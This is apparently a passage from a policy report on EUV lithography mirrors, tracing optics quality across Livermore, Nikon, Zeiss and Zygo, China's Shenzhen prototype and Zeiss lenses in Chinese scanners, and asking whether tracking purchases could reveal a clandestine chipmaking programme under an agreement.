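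The workshop delivered a trial set of four mirrors by March 2000 and a better set within about a year. The trial set had an average wavefront error of 1.20 nm, above the diffraction limit of 0.96 nm. *At-wavelength characterization of the EUV Engineering Test Stand Set-2 optic*, by Naulleau, Goldberg and colleagues, reports an error of about 0.6 nm in the middle of the field for the second set. Livermore coated the trial mirrors one at a time, and the wavelengths they reflected best differed by about 0.03 nm. It coated the second set in a single run on a larger machine and cut the spread to 0.01 nm.

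The prototype printed its first images by early 2001, less than four years after the consortium began. The optics were sturdy enough that, after the team removed and reinstalled them three times in nine months, tilting one mirror by six millionths of a radian corrected the remaining distortion. Lee, Bjorkholm and colleagues (2002) reported printing lines 100 nm wide while scanning. That is more than twice the width that DUV scanners can print today, but the prototype was meant to collect data for the companies that would build commercial machines.

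For finer patterns, the laboratories turned to a two-mirror research tool with an NA of 0.3. Zeiss polished two sets of mirrors from Zerodur and sold them to the laboratories, which coated them at Livermore. *Sub-diffraction-limited multilayer coatings* (Soufli, Hudyma and colleagues, 2007) gives a figure error of 0.43 nm for the more difficult mirror in the first set and 0.21 nm for its replacement in the second. Goldberg (2004) reported a wavefront error of 0.55 nm for the assembled optics.

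Zygo made the optics for the successor, which has an NA of 0.5. SEMATECH finished the design in 2007 and began building in late 2011, and the first two sets of optics were complete by 2015. Naulleau reported a wavefront error of 0.21 nm in the middle of the field, against a specification of 0.5 nm. *Achieving diffraction-limited performance on the Berkeley MET5* reports an error of 0.31 nm, measured after Berkeley installed one set. Livermore supplied the coatings and Zeiss the illuminator, so even this small tool needed mirrors or coatings from three organisations.

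### Nikon and Canon

Nikon did far more of the work itself. Its researchers helped to print patterns with 13 nm light in 1993. Its full-size machine, EUV1, has six projection mirrors and an NA of 0.25. *Development progress of optics for extreme ultraviolet lithography at Nikon* (2009) gives a wavefront error of 0.4 nm, which is well within the diffraction limit but larger than the 0.27 nm (one fiftieth of a wavelength) suggested for production.

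*Development of Full-Field Extreme Ultraviolet Exposure Tools* (Murakami, 2012) describes how Nikon improved its mirror measurements. Nikon's older interferometers left a wide gap between the mirror and the reference lens, and small air movements in that gap disturbed the measurements. Nikon built a new instrument with the lens almost touching the mirror. The lens surface had to have the same aspheric shape as the mirror, so each mirror needed its own lens. Repeated measurements then agreed to within 0.002 nm, or 0.006 nm if operators removed the mirror and put it back between measurements. Their accuracy still depended on the lens, which Nikon checked by other methods.

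Nikon used this instrument and ion beam figuring to make mirrors with errors of about 0.1 nm or less at all three scales. It measured mid-spatial roughness with a commercial interference microscope and finer roughness with an atomic force microscope, both ordinary laboratory equipment. For tests with EUV light, it worked with Canon on an instrument at a University of Hyogo synchrotron.

Nikon's EUV1 had good mirrors, but other problems kept it from running well. The illuminator darkened faster than Nikon expected because carbon was building up on its mirrors. Engineers traced most of the carbon to a coolant leak and stopped the darkening by letting a little oxygen into the chamber during exposure. The light source also delivered only a few watts.

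Selete, a Japanese research consortium, tested a Nikon EUV1, and *Recent progress in developing an extreme ultraviolet full-field exposure tool at Selete* (2009) reports 25 nm lines with the stages still and 45 nm lines while scanning. Nikon later printed 32 nm lines across a whole wafer by scanning. It then decided to skip a generation. Murakami argued that a machine this expensive should serve several generations of chips, which called for an NA above 0.4, even though a foreign competitor was about to ship machines with an NA of 0.33. Neither Nikon nor Canon ever sold a production EUV scanner. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, both struggled to make wafers reliably and at scale.

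Nikon is probably the best model for a state that wants to build EUV optics on its own. Although it was already a leading maker of DUV scanners, Nikon took about sixteen years to get from its first EUV patterns to a wavefront error of 0.4 nm. Its purchases would have revealed little, because it designed the unusual instruments itself.

### Zeiss

Zeiss dates its EUV work to a workshop with chipmakers and research institutes in 1995. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first scanner for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC began commercial production with EUV in 2019, twenty-four years after the workshop.

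Problems other than the mirrors caused some of that delay. In 2012 Murakami listed the remaining obstacles to using EUV in factories as source power, the quality of the light-sensitive resist and mask-inspection equipment. Zeiss had already made a mirror with a figure error of 0.04 nm by 2007. A newcomer could therefore need much less than twenty-four years for the optics, especially if it can study finished machines and hire people who have built them.

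ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) puts the research and development for High-NA optics at about ten million working hours, or roughly 6,000 years of work for one full-time employee. Alongside the optics, ZEISS and ASML had to develop a machine to measure the mirrors, because nothing suitable existed. It weighs 150 tonnes and uses vacuum chambers about five metres across. In 2024, ZEISS expected the first mass-produced High-NA chips in 2025, but its *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) gave the date as 2026.

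Zeiss usually publishes the figure errors of its mirrors, not the wavefront error of the whole system. The production allowance of 0.05 nm per mirror corresponds to about 0.25 nm for the whole system, and the High-NA target of 0.03 nm to about 0.15 nm. Both estimates exclude errors from coating, mounting and alignment.

| Optics | Ready | Projection mirrors | NA | Wavefront error | Polished by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
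| 10X microstepper | 1998 | 2 | 0.088 | 0.6 nm | Richmond workshop |
| Engineering Test Stand, trial set | 2000 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.2 nm (average) | Richmond workshop |
| Engineering Test Stand, second set | about 2001 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 nm (mid-field) | Richmond workshop |
| American research tool | about 2004 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.55 nm | Zeiss |
| Nikon EUV1 | 2009 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.4 nm | Nikon |
| Successor research tool | about 2015 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.21 nm (mid-field) | Zygo |
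| ASML standard production scanner | 2017 | 6 | 0.33 | about 0.25 nm (estimate) | Zeiss |
| ASML High-NA scanner | about 2024 | 6 | 0.55 | about 0.15 nm (estimate) | Zeiss |

### A few good mirrors or a steady supply

Only three workshops polished the mirrors in the table. At least Zeiss, Zygo and Nikon can make a handful of mirrors good enough to print fine patterns, and a well-funded newcomer might also be able to.

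Zeiss has made far more EUV mirrors than the other two. ASML has shipped hundreds of EUV scanners, according to AI Futures Project, and even two hundred would contain 1,200 projection mirrors. All the other workshops together are known to have made a few dozen.

The Richmond workshop took about three and a half years to make the eight mirrors for the Engineering Test Stand. At the same pace, the 240 projection mirrors for forty slow scanners would take more than a century. This estimate is too long, because the workshop spent much of its time learning and later mirrors would go faster. But a state that has made one excellent mirror has done only a small part of the work needed to evade a cap on capacity.

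Even Zeiss struggles to keep up with demand. In *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, van Gerven (2026) reported in August that an EUV mirror takes months to make and that production is hard to scale. Zeiss has held up the supply of scanners twice, first when chipmakers adopted EUV for mass production and again during the pandemic chip boom. It has now expanded its semiconductor headquarters in Oberkochen and is adding capacity at a second site. ASML plans to raise its EUV capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. Both increases would bring capacity to about 1.7 times the present level, and mirror supply would have to grow with it.

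### What the sale of a finished mirror would reveal

ASML owns 24.9 per cent of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes lithography optics. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and Zeiss describes its EUV systems as unique to ASML. ASML is therefore normally the only buyer of projection mirrors for production scanners.

The sale of such a mirror to anyone else would therefore be a clearer warning than the sale of any other optical input. A clandestine programme needs projection mirrors and may not be able to make them, and only one established seller exists. No telescope, satellite or gyroscope uses a large off-axis mirror with a figure error below 0.05 nm and a coating for 13.5 nm light. A mirror with the same shape as ASML's would suggest that the buyer was copying or repairing an ASML machine, while any other shape would suggest a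 new design.

Diversion would also be hard to hide from ASML, because each scanner needs a complete set of mirrors, and when mirrors are scarce, a missing one delays a customer's machine. Rejected and experimental mirrors would be easier to divert unnoticed, because no customer is waiting for them. A mirror with an error of 0.1 nm would fail Zeiss's production standard but would be as good as Nikon's mirrors. For a complete account, inspectors would have to count rejected mirrors as well as delivered ones.

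Some EUV mirrors are used in equipment other than scanners, so not every sale should cause alarm. Zygo delivered curved EUV mirrors to Livermore and to DESY, a German research centre, for experiments with free-electron lasers between 2007 and 2010. Zeiss SMT also sells photomask equipment, which contains mirrors if it works with EUV light. These mirrors are easy to tell apart from scanner optics if the record gives their size and shape, but not if it lists them only as "EUV mirror".

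Zygo deserves as much attention as Zeiss because it has sold EUV optics to a wide range of customers. Glatzel and colleagues report that it had been making off-axis mirrors for an unnamed large maker of chip equipment since 2007. A buyer Zeiss turned away could try Zygo. Nikon can also make EUV mirrors, though it has no published history of selling them to others.

Monitoring orders to Zeiss is unlikely to expose a careful state. Such a state would never place an order, because Zeiss would refuse it and probably report it. Inspectors are more likely to learn of an enquiry than of a sale, and they would learn of neither if the state took its mirrors from a used scanner or polished them domestically.

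### Designs with fewer mirrors

All of this assumes a programme would copy ASML's layout of six projection mirrors. The American research tools used only two, and with fewer mirrors, each can have larger figure errors. A state could hope to build a simpler machine with mirrors it can already make.

The research tools need fewer mirrors because they project a much smaller image. The 0.3-NA tool has a field of 0.6 by 0.2 mm, so it would need more than 7,000 exposures to cover one 26 by 33 mm field of a production scanner. At one exposure a second, one layer of one wafer would take nearly a week, and each patch would have to line up with its neighbours to within a few nanometres. The 0.5-NA tool's field is one-twentieth the size of the 0.3-NA tool's.

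Scanning would help, but the 0.3-NA tool cannot scan with a normal EUV mask, which reflects light. The operators have to tilt the mask by 4 degrees to let the incoming beam past the mirrors. Soufli and colleagues calculate that the tilt shifts parts of the image by up to about 240 nm, so a rectangle on the mask prints as a trapezoid. This distortion does little harm in a single exposure of a test pattern. During a scan, however, each point on the wafer receives light from several parts of the field in turn, and the lines blur if those parts are distorted differently. A transmissive mask would reduce the shift to about 2 nm, but it would have to be a stencil or an extremely thin membrane to avoid absorbing the light.

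Each mirror in a two-mirror system also has to correct more blur than it would in a six-mirror system. Designers correct blur by giving the mirrors aspheric shapes, and a larger aperture needs more correction. The mirrors of the 0.5-NA tool depart from a sphere by about 50 micrometres, roughly ten times as much as those of the 0.3-NA tool, which makes them harder to polish and measure. The smaller mirror also had to be thin to fit between its neighbour and the wafer. It is only about a fifth as stiff as its predecessor, so its mount and coating bend it more easily. Even with about twenty years of experience in EUV optics, Zygo needed several years to make these two-mirror systems.

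Nikon Precision's *LithoVision Presentations Highlight EUV HVM Challenges* shows the same trade-off among designs with an NA above 0.4. Six-mirror designs had a relatively large wavefront error. Eight-mirror designs had a small error but passed so little light that they needed a powerful source. Six-mirror designs with a hole in the middle of the beam had a small error and good transmission, but the hole degraded the image somewhat.

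It is tempting to assume that a design with fewer mirrors is always brighter, since every reflection costs about 30 per cent of the light. Soufli and colleagues show why this can be wrong. The light that a projection system can carry depends on

A × NA²,

where A is the area it exposes at one moment. A typical six-mirror design with an NA of 0.25 scores nearly nine times as high as the four-mirror Engineering Test Stand. The two extra reflections halve the light, which still leaves the six-mirror design more than four times ahead. The advantage is real only if the source can fill the larger system with light, and Soufli and colleagues warn that real EUV sources do so poorly. For a programme with a weak source, fewer reflections may well be the better choice.

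Shintake's 2024 proposal is the most serious challenge, because it combines two projection mirrors with a field large enough for a factory. With the 15-watt Shanghai source, each scanner would expose about 75 wafers an hour, so three would match one of ASML's. The design prints 24 nm lines, so it would need two interleaved exposures to reach the 13 nm that ASML's standard machine prints in one, which doubles the number of scanners to six. Those six contain twelve projection mirrors, which a workshop that can make only a few good mirrors a year could supply. The programme with forty slow copies of ASML's machine would need 240.

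The quality of those mirrors would still be a problem. If the system's total error has to stay within one fiftieth of a wavelength, each of the two mirrors can have a figure error of just under 0.1 nm. That is nearly twice the allowance for each mirror in a set of six, but only Zeiss, Zygo and Nikon are known to have reached it on aspheric mirrors for EUV lithography. The lower aperture might allow somewhat larger errors, because the depth of focus at an NA of 0.2 is about 2.7 times that at 0.33. The builders would also have to light a reflective mask without the tilt that stops the 0.3-NA tool from scanning.

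Small-field tools could still provide an early warning. According to Soufli and colleagues, chipmakers use them to develop resists and test masks four to five years before a new generation of chips goes into production. A clandestine programme would need to do the same work, and a pair of small EUV projection mirrors is much easier to ask for than a set of six large ones. The legitimate buyers are a few resist and mask laboratories, most of which know each other, so an order from an unfamiliar laboratory would be worth a visit.

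## The Shenzhen prototype and the mirrors China can make

China's EUV project is the closest thing to a real test of whether tracking purchases can reveal an undeclared scanner project. Its managers tried to keep it secret, though it is not clandestine in the sense used here. It needed foreign parts, and outsiders eventually learned of it.

### What Reuters reported

Nearly everything publicly known about the prototype comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies mainly on two anonymous people who know the project. They said a team of former ASML engineers finished the machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor because the team could not match the size of ASML's machine and made its own many times larger to get more power. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but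 had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The two people said the prototype fell short largely because researchers had struggled to obtain optical systems like those Zeiss makes. One of them said the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the machine operational by getting EUV light into its optical system. The optics still needed significant refinement.

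The project salvages other parts from older ASML machines or buys them from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using networks of intermediary companies to hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed.

Named organisations and public documents support only some of this.

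| Claim | Who or what supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The prototype exists, makes EUV light and has made no chips | Two anonymous people |
| The Changchun institute connected the light to the optics | One anonymous person |
| The project uses salvaged and second-hand parts and intermediaries | Two anonymous people |
| It uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon | Two anonymous people; Canon was not aware of such reports and Nikon declined to comment |
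| No customer in China has ever bought an EUV system | ASML |
| Sellers auctioned older ASML lithography equipment in China in October 2025 | Listings on Alibaba's auction site |
| China offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses from 3 to 5 million yuan | Government policy documents |
| The Changchun institute offered lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries | The institute's website |

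Zeiss declined to comment. The Chinese authorities did not respond, nor did Huawei, which the sources said coordinates the work. In autumn 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing EUV equipment. He did not confirm the Shenzhen machine and, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), gave no timetable.

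Later accounts mostly retell the Reuters story, so they add little independent evidence. Some caution is reasonable, since The Asia Business Daily's *Developed but No Information* had already covered claims of a Huawei EUV machine in April 2025, which the industry doubted for lack of details. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* warns that false reports about Chinese lithography are common, but treats the Reuters investigation as realistic. The Reuters story also includes details that would embarrass the project, such as the weak optics and the missed size target, so its sources are less likely to have been passing on propaganda.

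Even if every detail is right, generating EUV light proves little about the mirrors. Projection mirrors with figure errors of 1 nm would deliver about as much light to the wafer as perfect ones, but would lose the fine pattern. A prototype can therefore be "operational" for testing its light source while its mirrors are far too inaccurate to print a chip.

### Whether the second-hand parts included mirrors

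Reuters' sources did not say that any of the salvaged parts were EUV mirrors. The parts probably included no EUV mirrors, or at least not a full set. ASML has never sold an EUV system to a Chinese customer, so most of the older machines in China must be DUV scanners, whose lenses absorb EUV light. The scanners' stages, sensors and vibration isolation could still be useful in an EUV prototype.

Some EUV components seem to have reached the project, because the graduates take apart pieces of both EUV and DUV machines. A few of these could be mirrors, and even a damaged mirror would be valuable, since engineers could measure its shape and study its coating and mount. But the team probably doesn't have a complete set of Zeiss projection mirrors in good condition, given that its main problem is the optics.

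The parts from Nikon and Canon are harder to interpret. Nikon built six-mirror EUV optics for its EUV1, so a Nikon component could in theory be an EUV mirror. But both companies have sold far more DUV equipment, so these are more likely to be DUV parts.

### The complete optics Changchun has built

The Changchun institute had worked on EUV optics before the Shenzhen prototype. In 2017 it completed a national project on EUV lithography led by Jin Chunshui. After eight years of work, his team announced a two-mirror projection system with a wavefront error below 0.75 nm. The team had built an exposure tool around this system and printed lines 32 nm wide.

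A wavefront error of 0.75 nm is within the diffraction limit of 0.96 nm, and the image of a point of light would keep about 89 per cent of its ideal brightness. If the two mirrors contributed equally, each had a figure error of at most 0.27 nm. That is slightly better than the 0.332 nm a Chinese group later published for a small flat mirror, and more impressive because projection mirrors are curved. The American laboratories had reached a wavefront error of 0.6 nm with two mirrors in 1998 and 0.55 nm, with a larger aperture, in about 2004, so by this measure Changchun was at least thirteen years behind in 2017.

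The tool's field was probably tiny. Wang, in *EUVL Activities in China*, a talk about Chinese research up to 2015, lists a Changchun system with a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.25 and a field of 0.5 by 0.3 mm. If the finished tool followed that design, it would need about 5,700 exposures to cover the field of a production scanner. Its 32 nm lines would also be an undemanding test, because optics with that aperture could in principle print lines less than half as wide. (Wang gives a wavefront error of only 0.23 nm, but this is probably the error of the design on paper, before any errors in polishing and alignment.)

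The institute has also designed a full-size system. *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Objective Design Based on Grouping and Graphical User Interface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes projection optics with an arc-shaped field 26 mm long and 2 mm wide, as a production scanner would need. The largest mirror would be less than 400 mm across. If the mirrors were 10 cm thick, each would use less than half the glass of the 60 cm bodies assumed earlier, so a programme's glass orders would be smaller and easier to miss.

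Before any manufacturing errors, the design's wavefront error is just under one fiftieth of a wavelength, or 0.27 nm, which is the limit suggested for a whole production system with those errors included. Even with six mirrors polished to 0.05 nm, the total would be about 0.36 nm, close to what Nikon achieved in 2009. The mirrors would also depart from a sphere by up to 45 micrometres, nearly as much as the mirrors for Zygo's 0.5-NA research tool, which took several years to make.

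China began developing optics with NAs of 0.33 and 0.55 in 2017, the same as those of ASML's two generations of EUV scanner. The research has also continued in public. *Wavefront aberrations induced by coatings in high-precision imaging systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates how coatings distort the image in a six-mirror EUV system with an NA of 0.25. A group that plans to assemble complete optics would work on this sort of problem, but a simulation doesn't show that anyone has made the mirrors.

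Zeiss's progress is a rough guide to how fast Changchun might have improved since 2017. Zeiss went from a figure error of 0.35 nm on an unfinished mirror in 2000 to 0.04 nm on a mirror in 2007. At that pace, Changchun would have reached production quality by about 2024. The complaints about the prototype's optics suggest that it did not, or that it could make one excellent mirror but not a matching set. Either way, the institute is close enough that inspectors could not assume it will need foreign mirrors for another ten years.

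### How forecasters arrive at the late 2030s

In June 2026, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most explicit forecast of when Chinese EUV scanners will be in large-scale commercial use for chips at the 5 nm generation or better. The group used two calculations based on ASML's history.

One calculation estimates when China's EUV industry as a whole could reach commercial production, assuming it takes as long as it did elsewhere. That was 23 years, from the founding of the American EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's commercial 5 nm production in 2020. China made EUV a national goal in its 2015 industrial plan, and its efforts became much more serious around 2021. Counting 23 years from those dates gives 2038 or 2044.

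The other calculation starts from the forecasters' judgment that the Shenzhen prototype was roughly equivalent to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML and its customers then needed 12 to 14 years to reach 5 nm production. Adding that to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

Both results depend heavily on the starting point. Jin's team must have begun work around 2009, and 23 years from then is 2032. The Shenzhen machine had printed no chips, however, so it might be more like ASML's first working prototype of 2001, in which case adding 19 years to 2025 gives 2044. One company's history is not enough to determine which starting point is right. AI Futures Project presents these dates as a baseline to adjust.

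Other forecasts rest on expert judgement. In September 2026, DIGITIMES reported assessments from the bank UBS and from Zeiss that China may be 10 to 15 years from a domestic EUV machine. Zeiss is well placed to judge how hard the mirrors are to make, but it also benefits when investors believe its lead is safe.

South Korean specialists disagree about China's chances. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible, according to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026). Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade* reports his remarks more fully, including his view that high-volume manufacturing within ten years is unlikely. Kwon Seok-joon of Sungkyunkwan University is more optimistic. TrendForce's headline, *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026), gives his date as 2030, but in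 the article he predicts a Chinese ASML within a decade.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government target (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm (AI Futures Project) | Pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 |
| Kwon (TrendForce) | A "Chinese ASML" | by about 2036 |
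| Ahn (Lokmat Times) | High-volume manufacturing | probably after 2036 |
| UBS and Zeiss (DIGITIMES) | Domestic EUV | about 2036–2041 |
| AI Futures Project, by machine | Large-scale commercial use | 2037–2039 |
| AI Futures Project, by industry | Large-scale commercial use | 2038–2044 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasts using different milestones. Forecasts of working chips in 2030 and commercial production in 2038 could both be correct, since ASML needed more than ten years to get from demonstration machines to commercial use. AI Futures Project criticises a question about a "fully functional" machine on the forecasting site Metaculus because a single prototype might meet that description many years before a factory could rely on such machines.

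### What could speed up the mirrors, and what could slow them

Chinese engineers already know which approach works. They can skip liquid xenon, for example, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. The advantage is smaller for the mirrors, because their recipe has been public for two decades and the remaining difficulty is carrying it out to within 0.05 nm.

Reuters' sources thought the prototype would have been almost impossible to build without hiring ASML veterans, many of them recently retired. Secrecy agreements do little to prevent such moves. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with state support.

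ASML does not polish its own projection mirrors. Its former staff know how to align the optics and what quality to require, but the people who know how to achieve that quality work at Zeiss. The best-known recruit, Lin Nan, led ASML's light source technology. Reuters described no recruits from Zeiss, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. The third phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. AI Futures Project also expects Chinese demand to exceed 100 EUV machines a year, compared with tens a year when ASML began selling them. With a larger budget, Changchun could polish many mirrors in parallel and discard the bad ones, but it would still need an instrument to identify them.

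AI could help in the same uneven way. AI Futures Project expects coding agents to speed up control and measurement software, and better simulations to replace some physical experiments. In mirror making, AI could improve optical designs, calculate dwell times faster and help find error patterns in an interferometer. It could not speed up an ion beam that removes a few nanometres per second. AI Futures Project calls the size of AI's effect a large source of uncertainty and leaves it out of its baseline forecast.

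A brighter light source could make up for poor coatings but not for misshapen mirrors. Researchers on a project associated with Tsinghua University hope to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator. Li reported that long-term stability, as well as power, is a major challenge for Langdao Silex's 15-watt source.

Several things could slow China down. Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders in optics and lasers, respectively, before EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university and state research projects. All the parts also have to be ready at the same time. Chinese producers have less than 1 per cent of the market even for the light-sensitive resists that DUV machines use, and they have barely begun work on EUV resists, so a scanner with perfect mirrors could still depend on Japanese resist.

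Chipmakers also have to be willing to use an unfinished machine. ASML improved its scanners by running them in its customers' factories, especially at TSMC. Chinese chipmakers have preferred to buy from ASML whenever they could, but export controls are changing that. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines.

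Announcements are a poor guide to progress on any of these points. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports Ahn's view that China may be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, pointed to pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract funding. Under an agreement, an inspector would have the opposite problem, because a state hiding a scanner programme would have good reason to understate its progress.

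### A few slow machines could be enough

The commercial forecasts are estimates of when Chinese scanners could earn money for a chipmaker. A profitable scanner has to run day and night, expose wafers quickly and produce few faulty chips. A state trying to evade a cap could accept a machine that does none of these things.

Ten scanners that each expose five wafers an hour and work only half the time would make about 219,000 exposures a year, roughly what one ASML scanner makes in six weeks. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, that is 14,600 finished wafers. A wafer has room for about 60 large AI processors, so if only one in five works, a state with these scanners would get about 175,000 processors a year. No company would build a business on these machines, but that many undeclared processors could matter a great deal if an agreement held everyone else to a limit.

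Accepting a poor yield helps only if some chips work, but mirrors with large errors would spoil every chip on the wafer in the same way. The state could choose a coarser pattern that tolerates more blur, but the chips would be less capable.

It would also need more than one good set of mirrors. Ten scanners that copied ASML's layout would contain 60 projection mirrors. Making them would take 26 years at the Richmond workshop's pace, or three years if Changchun could make 20 a year.

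Tracking mirror purchases would therefore stop being a reliable way to detect Chinese scanners sometime between the first working chips and commercial production. If the people close to the Shenzhen project are right about 2030, China might be able to equip a handful of slow scanners with its own mirrors in the early or mid-2030s. From then on, a lack of orders at Zeiss would no longer be good evidence that China wasn't building scanners, but inspectors who planned around the commercial forecasts could go on trusting it for several more years.

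### Did purchases reveal the project, or did people?

The project became public because insiders talked to Reuters despite elaborate precautions. Recruits received identity cards in false names and were told that nobody outside could know they were there. Huawei kept its teams apart and restricted the phones of those on the more sensitive tasks. But the wider effort involved thousands of engineers, and a few of them were enough to expose it.

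There were signs of the recruitment well before that. China began its drive to hire chip experts from abroad in 2019, and two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching staff since at least 2020. The policy documents describing the signing bonuses, the Changchun institute's advertisement and eight patent applications from Lin's group were all public. In April 2025, Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting employees of Western technology companies. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

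Those signs showed that China wanted to build lithography machines, which it had never hidden, but not that a prototype existed or where it was. The clear warning came only in December 2025, six years after the recruitment drive began and several months after the machine first worked. Whistleblowers may be reliable in the end, but here they were late, and tracking purchases is mainly supposed to provide early warning.

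The purchases seem to have raised no public alarm. Anyone could see the auction listings that Reuters reviewed, but old DUV equipment has many ordinary buyers, and only reporters who already knew what to look for recognized what the listings meant. Intermediary companies made other sales look unrelated. If the optics were made from Chinese glass and coatings and shaped on Chinese machines, the most revealing part of the scanner may have been built without any foreign orders.

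This is weaker evidence against tripwires than it seems. No agreement required sellers to report sales of lithography parts or gave inspectors a right to see the records, so the case did not test such a system. Intelligence agencies may also have spotted some of the purchases and kept quiet. And the project apparently could not buy the mirrors it wanted most, which suggests that ASML's contracts, export controls and the small number of suppliers blocked the most direct route.

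An insider's claim is hard to check, as the doubts about Huawei in April 2025 showed, and a purchase of used scanner parts is hard to interpret. An inspector with both could compare the parts the insider described with the serial numbers of machines that had left their registered owners. European privacy laws limit how closely ASML can follow its former employees, but they would not stop it from tracking its old machines.

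## Zeiss lenses in a Chinese lithography machine

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai equipment maker, was building DUV scanners with projection lenses from Zeiss. The report concerned lenses, not EUV mirrors, but ASML is Zeiss's only customer for both, and Yuliangsheng apparently got the lenses anyway.

### What is known about the lenses

TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* gives the fullest account. Two people familiar with the matter said Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss lenses. Zeiss replied that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders said such lenses were available on China's secondary market.

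Zeiss could sell every lens to ASML, and ASML could sell every scanner to a lawful buyer, and a lens could still reach Yuliangsheng afterwards. The insiders explained where such lenses could come from but not where these did, and nobody has described an actual sale. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that only some of the prototypes rely on foreign components. TNW had not verified the report and stressed that nobody in it alleged anything unlawful.

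It is unclear who makes the machine, so an inspector would have to identify its owner before asking about the lenses. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story from July, names a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker. Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from the older lithography company SMEE, and records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address. The reported production plans also differ, with about five machines in 2026 in the July reports and 12 in the Financial Times.

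China may not always need foreign lenses. According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, Huawei's investment arm and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics maker. Castech, which advertises ion beam figuring to any customer, spun the firm off in 2022. TNW reports that the investors paid about $15 million for a 37 per cent stake, which values the firm at roughly $40 million, very little for a company that has to catch up with Zeiss.

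### Optical parts for older scanners

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese chip factories were upgrading ASML scanners they already owned, such as the Twinscan NXT:1980i, with parts from the secondary market. Fudzilla lists wafer stages, lenses and sensors among the parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that some parts came from scanners used outside China, and that independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed them.

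Export rules let ASML maintain these machines but not improve them much. The factories got around that limit by upgrading the machines without ASML. Enforcement is difficult because many scanner components are designed to be replaced, and an outsider can hardly tell a repair from an upgrade.

This may not work well, for technical reasons. According to Asia Times, taking a scanner apart can let in particles and lose the reference points that link the optics to the stages, and restoring those points requires software keys from the manufacturer. However, the factories reportedly improved their machines, so these obstacles can apparently be overcome in some cases.

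Several outlets covered these stories, all relying on the same two Financial Times reports. Neither report proves that a particular lens changed hands, but together they make a market in used lithography optics plausible, especially given how many scanners China has.

### Why an exclusive seller was not enough

Zeiss lenses reach China inside ASML scanners, and most of those sales are lawful. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* criticises the rules for barring only certain Chinese companies from buying advanced DUV equipment while allowing exports to the rest of the country. A permitted buyer can therefore resell a machine to another company in China, and because nothing crosses a border, Dutch officials receive no new licence application.

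China has plenty of lenses to resell. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by an engineer with 30 years in lithography, puts the number of immersion scanners there at about 350. Immersion scanners are the most advanced DUV machines and have a layer of water between lens and wafer. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) also describes hundreds of ASML machines in China. Twelve Yuliangsheng machines would need twelve lenses, about one for every thirty immersion scanners in the country. Some of those scanners may be idle, because two Chinese memory makers have reportedly bought enough for three years of expansion.

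An old Zeiss lens might be good enough for Yuliangsheng's machine. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* compares the machine to a model ASML designed in 2008, and factories are most likely to sell or break up scanners of that age.

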